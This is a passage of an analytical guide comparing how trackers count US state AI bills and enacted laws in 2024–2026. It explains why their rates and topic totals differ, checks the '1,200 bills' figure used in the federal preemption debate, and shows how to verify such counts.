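About 12 percent of the bills on both MultiState's and the Transparency Coalition's lists became law, although one list is twice as long as the other. FPF's 9.5 percent is a different kind of rate, so it isn't directly comparable.

FPF counted bills that had passed both chambers, whether or not a governor had signed them. When the supplement came out, governors had signed 11 of the 20, and the other nine, eight from California and one from New York, were still awaiting a governor's decision. Counting only signed bills gives a rate of 5.2 percent.

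FPF's rate is also too low in one respect, because its 210 bills include some that deal only with government use of AI, while its 20 successes exclude them. Dividing 20 by the roughly 160 bills that would put obligations on industry gives 12.5 percent, close to the other two trackers' rates. The figure is approximate because FPF doesn't publish the rate this way, but it removes most of the apparent difference.

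These rates are valid only when both counts come from the same tracker. Dividing the NYU center's 159 laws by the Transparency Coalition's 600 bills would give an enactment rate of more than 26 percent, which is not the rate for either list. The rates also count bills that carried over into 2026 as failures, though some could still pass.

MultiState's figures do allow a comparison between years. In 2024 it counted 635 bills, of which 99, or 15.6 percent, became law. The number of laws rose by almost half in 2025, but the number of bills nearly doubled, so the share that became law fell.

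### Why topic totals add up to too much

NCSL's September 2025 slides give the number of bills in each of 17 topics. Private sector use has the most bills (475), followed by government use (251) and criminal use (195). Judicial use has the fewest (31).

The 17 topic totals add up to 2,223, but NCSL had only about 1,140 bills at that point, so the average bill appears under about two topics. For example, a bill requiring hospitals to tell patients about AI could count under health, notification and private sector use. The topics' shares of all bills therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

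The method can change which topic looks biggest. In the chart of NCSL's bills by Gluck and colleagues, private sector use ranks fourth, with 10.5 percent, behind health, government and education. FPF doesn't explain how it dealt with bills that have several topics. Putting each bill under only one topic would produce this kind of change, because "private sector use" often accompanies a more specific label.

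Topic totals also change after they are first reported. IAPP later cited an NCSL count of 589 private sector bills for 2025, 24 percent more than the slides show. Most legislatures had finished by September, so NCSL staff had probably added or relabeled bills since the slides' data was collected.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) also has overlapping groups. It says it classified bills by their primary focus, but it reports nine successful bills on particular uses of AI, ten on particular technologies and eight on liability and accountability. Those add up to 27, but only 20 bills passed. Utah's law on mental health chatbots is in all three groups.

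Trackers' totals can differ even on a narrow topic. For 2025, Brennen counted two states with new companion chatbot laws, California and New York. The Transparency Coalition named four states with chatbot laws, adding Maine and Utah. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) added New Hampshire, for a total of five. Much of the difference again comes from definitions. Companion chatbots are meant to form relationships with users, whereas Maine's law is about telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot.

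### Totals for 2026

Engine published the highest total for 2026. In the summer, it reported more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states, which would be about a quarter more than MultiState's figure for all of 2025. Engine does not cite a source or explain which bills it counts, and the total may include bills carried over from 2025.

Still, the number of bills probably increased. FPF's policy director, Justine Gluck, said in June that legislators had already introduced more bills than in 2025, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026) announced on December 1 a technology trade group's finding that nearly every state in session had introduced AI legislation, but it gives no total.

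Early counts also varied. One month into the year, IAPP cited estimates of at least 240 new bills, while Troutman Pepper Locke was tracking 300.

Trackers agree more closely on the number of chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which FPF updates on Thursdays, counts nearly 100 introduced bills, close to the counts by Engine and Brennen.

Brennen's midyear count of laws is now out of date because California acted later. MultiState reports that the state's legislature considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half, and that Governor Newsom signed several by the September 30 deadline. The NYU center publishes its full-year summary each December.

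### Which tracker suits which question

MultiState is the best first choice for the number of AI bills in a year because it states its definition and has totals for several years. NCSL is better for finding individual bills or researching one topic because its database is public and people have chosen the entries. Anyone who needs a total from NCSL should take it directly from the database and record the date.

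A company that wants to know which bills could create new obligations should start with FPF, or with the weekly posts on LexBlog while legislatures are in session. Both leave out too much to measure legislators' overall interest in AI. FPF counted only 27 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, while MultiState counted more than 240 in 2024 and 2025 alone.

The NYU center is the most useful source for the number of laws passed, particularly for questions involving data centers. The Transparency Coalition's report is a convenient guide to what the 2025 laws do, but the group campaigns for such laws. CAID suits researchers who want to search a large set of bills under a documented rule. Its bill texts come from Plural Policy rather than State Net, so researchers can also use it to find bills that both State Net and NCSL missed.

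State Net is worth paying for when someone has to follow particular bills daily, including their amendments and hearings. Its free counts are most useful early in the year, before the annual reports come out.

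## Using and checking a bill count in reporting and policy work

### Who cites State Net's AI counts

State Net's first AI count also appeared outside LexisNexis's own website, as advertising. The legal news site Above the Law published *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention To AI*, which is nearly word for word the 2023 Capitol Journal article that found AI measures in 28 states. The Above the Law version is labeled "Sponsored Content", has a LexisNexis copyright notice, and ends by inviting readers to talk to a State Net representative. Anyone who repeats the figure should credit LexisNexis, because Above the Law's reporters did not produce it.

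Elsewhere, LexisNexis cites its own data. Its articles of September 2023 and January 2026 attribute their counts to "the LexisNexis State Net" tracking system or database, which readers could mistake for an outside source.

Searches of news sites, academic papers and policy reports found no independent source that cites State Net for a count of AI bills. Such searches miss client memos and many paywalled newsletters, so there may be some use that the public can't see.

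The database is used much more widely than the counts, mostly through NCSL. For example, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*, a memo of January 30, 2026, uses NCSL's data to report that at least 41 states had introduced bills on AI and health.

Other writers have used a variety of sources:

| Who used the count | Where it came from | Figure |
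|---|---|---|
| Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) | BSA, a software industry group | 407 bills by February 7, 2024 |
| Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators* | Vanderbilt University's AI law database | 1,065 bills active in 2025 |
| Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health* | Their own search of LegiScan, a bill-tracking website | 143 bills, January 2022 to May 2025 |
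| Free State Foundation (2026) | NCSL | Over 800 bills by March 20, 2026 |
| Fortune (2026), running an Associated Press story | Future of Privacy Forum | More bills in 2026 than in 2025 |

Cost and access probably explain much of this. Researchers who want to read the bills need a list they can open, and State Net's list is for customers.

### The argument over 1,200 bills

Bill counts have most influenced the debate over federal preemption, in which national rules override state ones. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress did not pass, often said that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that a draft of President Trump's December 2025 executive order repeated the figure.

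The signed order left out the bill count. It instead argued against "the most onerous and excessive laws", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used the count at the signing ceremony, saying that more than 1,000 bills "to regulate AI" were going through state legislatures and that over 100 had passed.

In March 2026, while promoting the White House's plan for a national AI law, Sacks cited 1,200 bills introduced that year and described fifty states going in fifty directions. The next month, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, published a reply, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). Hayden wrote that only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills had become law in 2025 and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also reviewed 276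 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, had rules specific to AI developers or deployers (organizations that use AI in their work).

Hayden is right about the main point. Companies have to obey laws, and most bills never become law. Even the bills that pass often impose no requirements on private companies. But the reply mistakenly uses 2025 data to answer a remark about 2026, and at one point it wrongly refers to a patchwork of "1,200" laws, although Sacks had spoken of bills.

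It also describes the 26 laws too narrowly. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the source for the 26, classifies 16 of them as rules for deployers, including limits on how insurers' reviewers use AI to deny care and a rule that food delivery platforms let customers reach a human. So fewer than 26 are aimed at AI companies, which helps Hayden's case. But the rules for deployers also matter to a business worried about compliance.

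MultiState's count of 26 may be slightly too low, because its list omits SB 441, a Texas law that requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. The same article gives 26 as the number of laws with no mandates, such as those setting up study groups, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Two or three strict state laws, such as ones requiring outside audits, could cost an AI developer more than hundreds of bills on deepfakes or school budgets, so the case for preemption doesn't depend on there being 1,200 bills. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a California law can affect developers everywhere because many leading AI models come from there. In December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, complained that definitions, duties and enforcement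 differ from state to state. According to Jones, who announced its report, Illinois has passed legislation requiring outside audits of certain large AI developers.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said that only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus bills were substantive regulation, according to Winters and Weiland of the Consumer Federation of America. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, published in Hyperdimensional in January 2026, Ball wrote that a true patchwork of state laws was possible and "perhaps even likely". The two statements are compatible because a few dozen laws could conflict badly even if the rest of the bills were harmless.

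To show that state laws form a patchwork, someone has to name laws that are hard to follow at the same time. Hayden argues that state laws mostly share the same concerns, such as transparency and safety, but accepts that a federal standard could be useful. Hayden objects to preemption so broad that it would stop states from protecting children and consumers more strongly. The two sides are closer on this question than one would guess from the numbers they cite, because the executive order also told officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

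Counts by party need the same care. Winters and Weiland point out that 62 percent of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states that Trump won in 2024, which counters the idea that Democratic states are writing all the rules. But Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 percent, so Republican-leaning states passed about as many AI laws per state as Democratic-leaning ones. Republican-leaning states proposed only 42 percent of the bills, so Democratic-leaning states proposed considerably more per state.

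### How to check a count

The first step in checking a bill count is to find the original and record its date, its unit and its rule for including bills. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025) labels its count well in little space, stating that the data runs through September 30, 2025, and includes both new bills and those carried over from 2024. By contrast, *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits its figure of more than 1,500 bills to "one tally" in the passage where the number appears. That figure matches Engine's for 2026, but the match doesn't establish where it came from. Two outlets may also report the same number because they ran the same wire story, so their agreement alone doesn't confirm it.

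The next check is whether the total includes resolutions, companion bills and carryover. One bill can also appear several times in a raw search, which is an even more basic problem. LexisNexis' *State Net Help Center* has an entry on why this happens in a term search.

Shumate and colleagues' study of mental health bills shows how many bills these checks can remove. They searched LegiScan for bills that combined AI terms with health terms and found 793. They read these and rejected 523 as irrelevant. Of the remaining 270, they dropped 124, or 46 percent, as companion bills or older versions of the same bill. A final review removed three more, leaving 143, of which 20 had become law. A single-year count would probably have a smaller share of duplicates, because this search covered more than three years and so caught bills that continued from one session to the next.

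Counting bills carried over from the previous year can also exaggerate growth. Axios reported that BSA counted 407 bills in early February 2024, six times the 67 it had counted a year earlier. But states had introduced only 211 of the 407 in January. At that pace, they would have introduced about 50 more in the first week of February, so the remaining 150 or so probably dated from 2023. The earlier count included few such bills because most states were just starting their two-year sessions. Interest in AI grew quickly that year, but likely by less than a factor of six.

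The next step is to separate introduced bills from enacted ones and check that both counts follow the same rules. MultiState combined New York's companion bills in its list of enacted laws but left them separate in its list of introduced bills, so its enactment rate is a little too low. Its article also gives the rate as 10 percent, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12 percent, the figure Hayden uses.

The date of the data also matters. Winters and Weiland used an August 11 update and treated all 846 unsigned bills as failures, although California's governor was still signing bills that fall.

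Whether a count of AI bills is large depends on how many bills were filed in total. Winters and Weiland assumed nearly 250,000 state bills a year and concluded that AI accounted for 0.4 percent. Using the total of 135,500 that LexisNexis implies for 2025 doubles the share to 0.8 percent, which is still small.

Reporters and analysts can check a count by reading a sample of the bills on the legislatures' own websites. A random sample is best, since the bills that trackers and reporters name tend to be the interesting ones. They can read the latest version of each bill and note whether AI is central to it, whom it would bind and what happened to it. A sample of 50 is enough for a rough answer. If 20 of the 50 are not about AI, the share among all the counted bills is probably between about a quarter and a little over half.

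In 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills behind the 1,000-plus figure. In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, he estimated that about 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. That would leave about 60 bills out of 1,000. Gluck and colleagues' higher figure of 295 covers obligations on any business, not just developers.

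### The 1,200 figure, checked

Hayden's footnote for Sacks's remark cites a post on X from March 24, 2026, not a bill tracker. The figure most likely comes from a 2025 total, since MultiState and NCSL both counted about 1,200 bills for that year.

The 1,200 figure is less likely to be a 2026 count. Four days before the March post, the Free State Foundation used NCSL's data to put the year's total at just over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. That total could not plausibly have reached 1,200 in four days, though a tracker with a broader definition might already have counted that many. Engine's total passed 1,500 by the summer, so 1,200 would be too low for the full year.

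If the total came from MultiState, it is a count of bills under the firm's broad definition, and New York's companion bills are counted separately. It probably also includes some bills from 2024, because New Jersey and Virginia had sessions that ran from 2024 through 2025.

MultiState sorted the 136 laws enacted by November 21, 2025, by whether they place mandates on private developers or deployers, and readers can check the result against the 26 laws it lists. Nobody has published the same breakdown for all 1,208 introduced bills, so it would be wrong to call them "1,200 bills to regulate AI."

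A writer who wants a figure for March 2026 should use NCSL's count and give its date. For 2025, an accurate summary would be: "MultiState counted 1,208 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, using a broad definition that includes self-driving cars and study committees. Of these, 145 became law. Twenty-six of the 136 enacted by November 21 placed mandates on private developers or users of AI."
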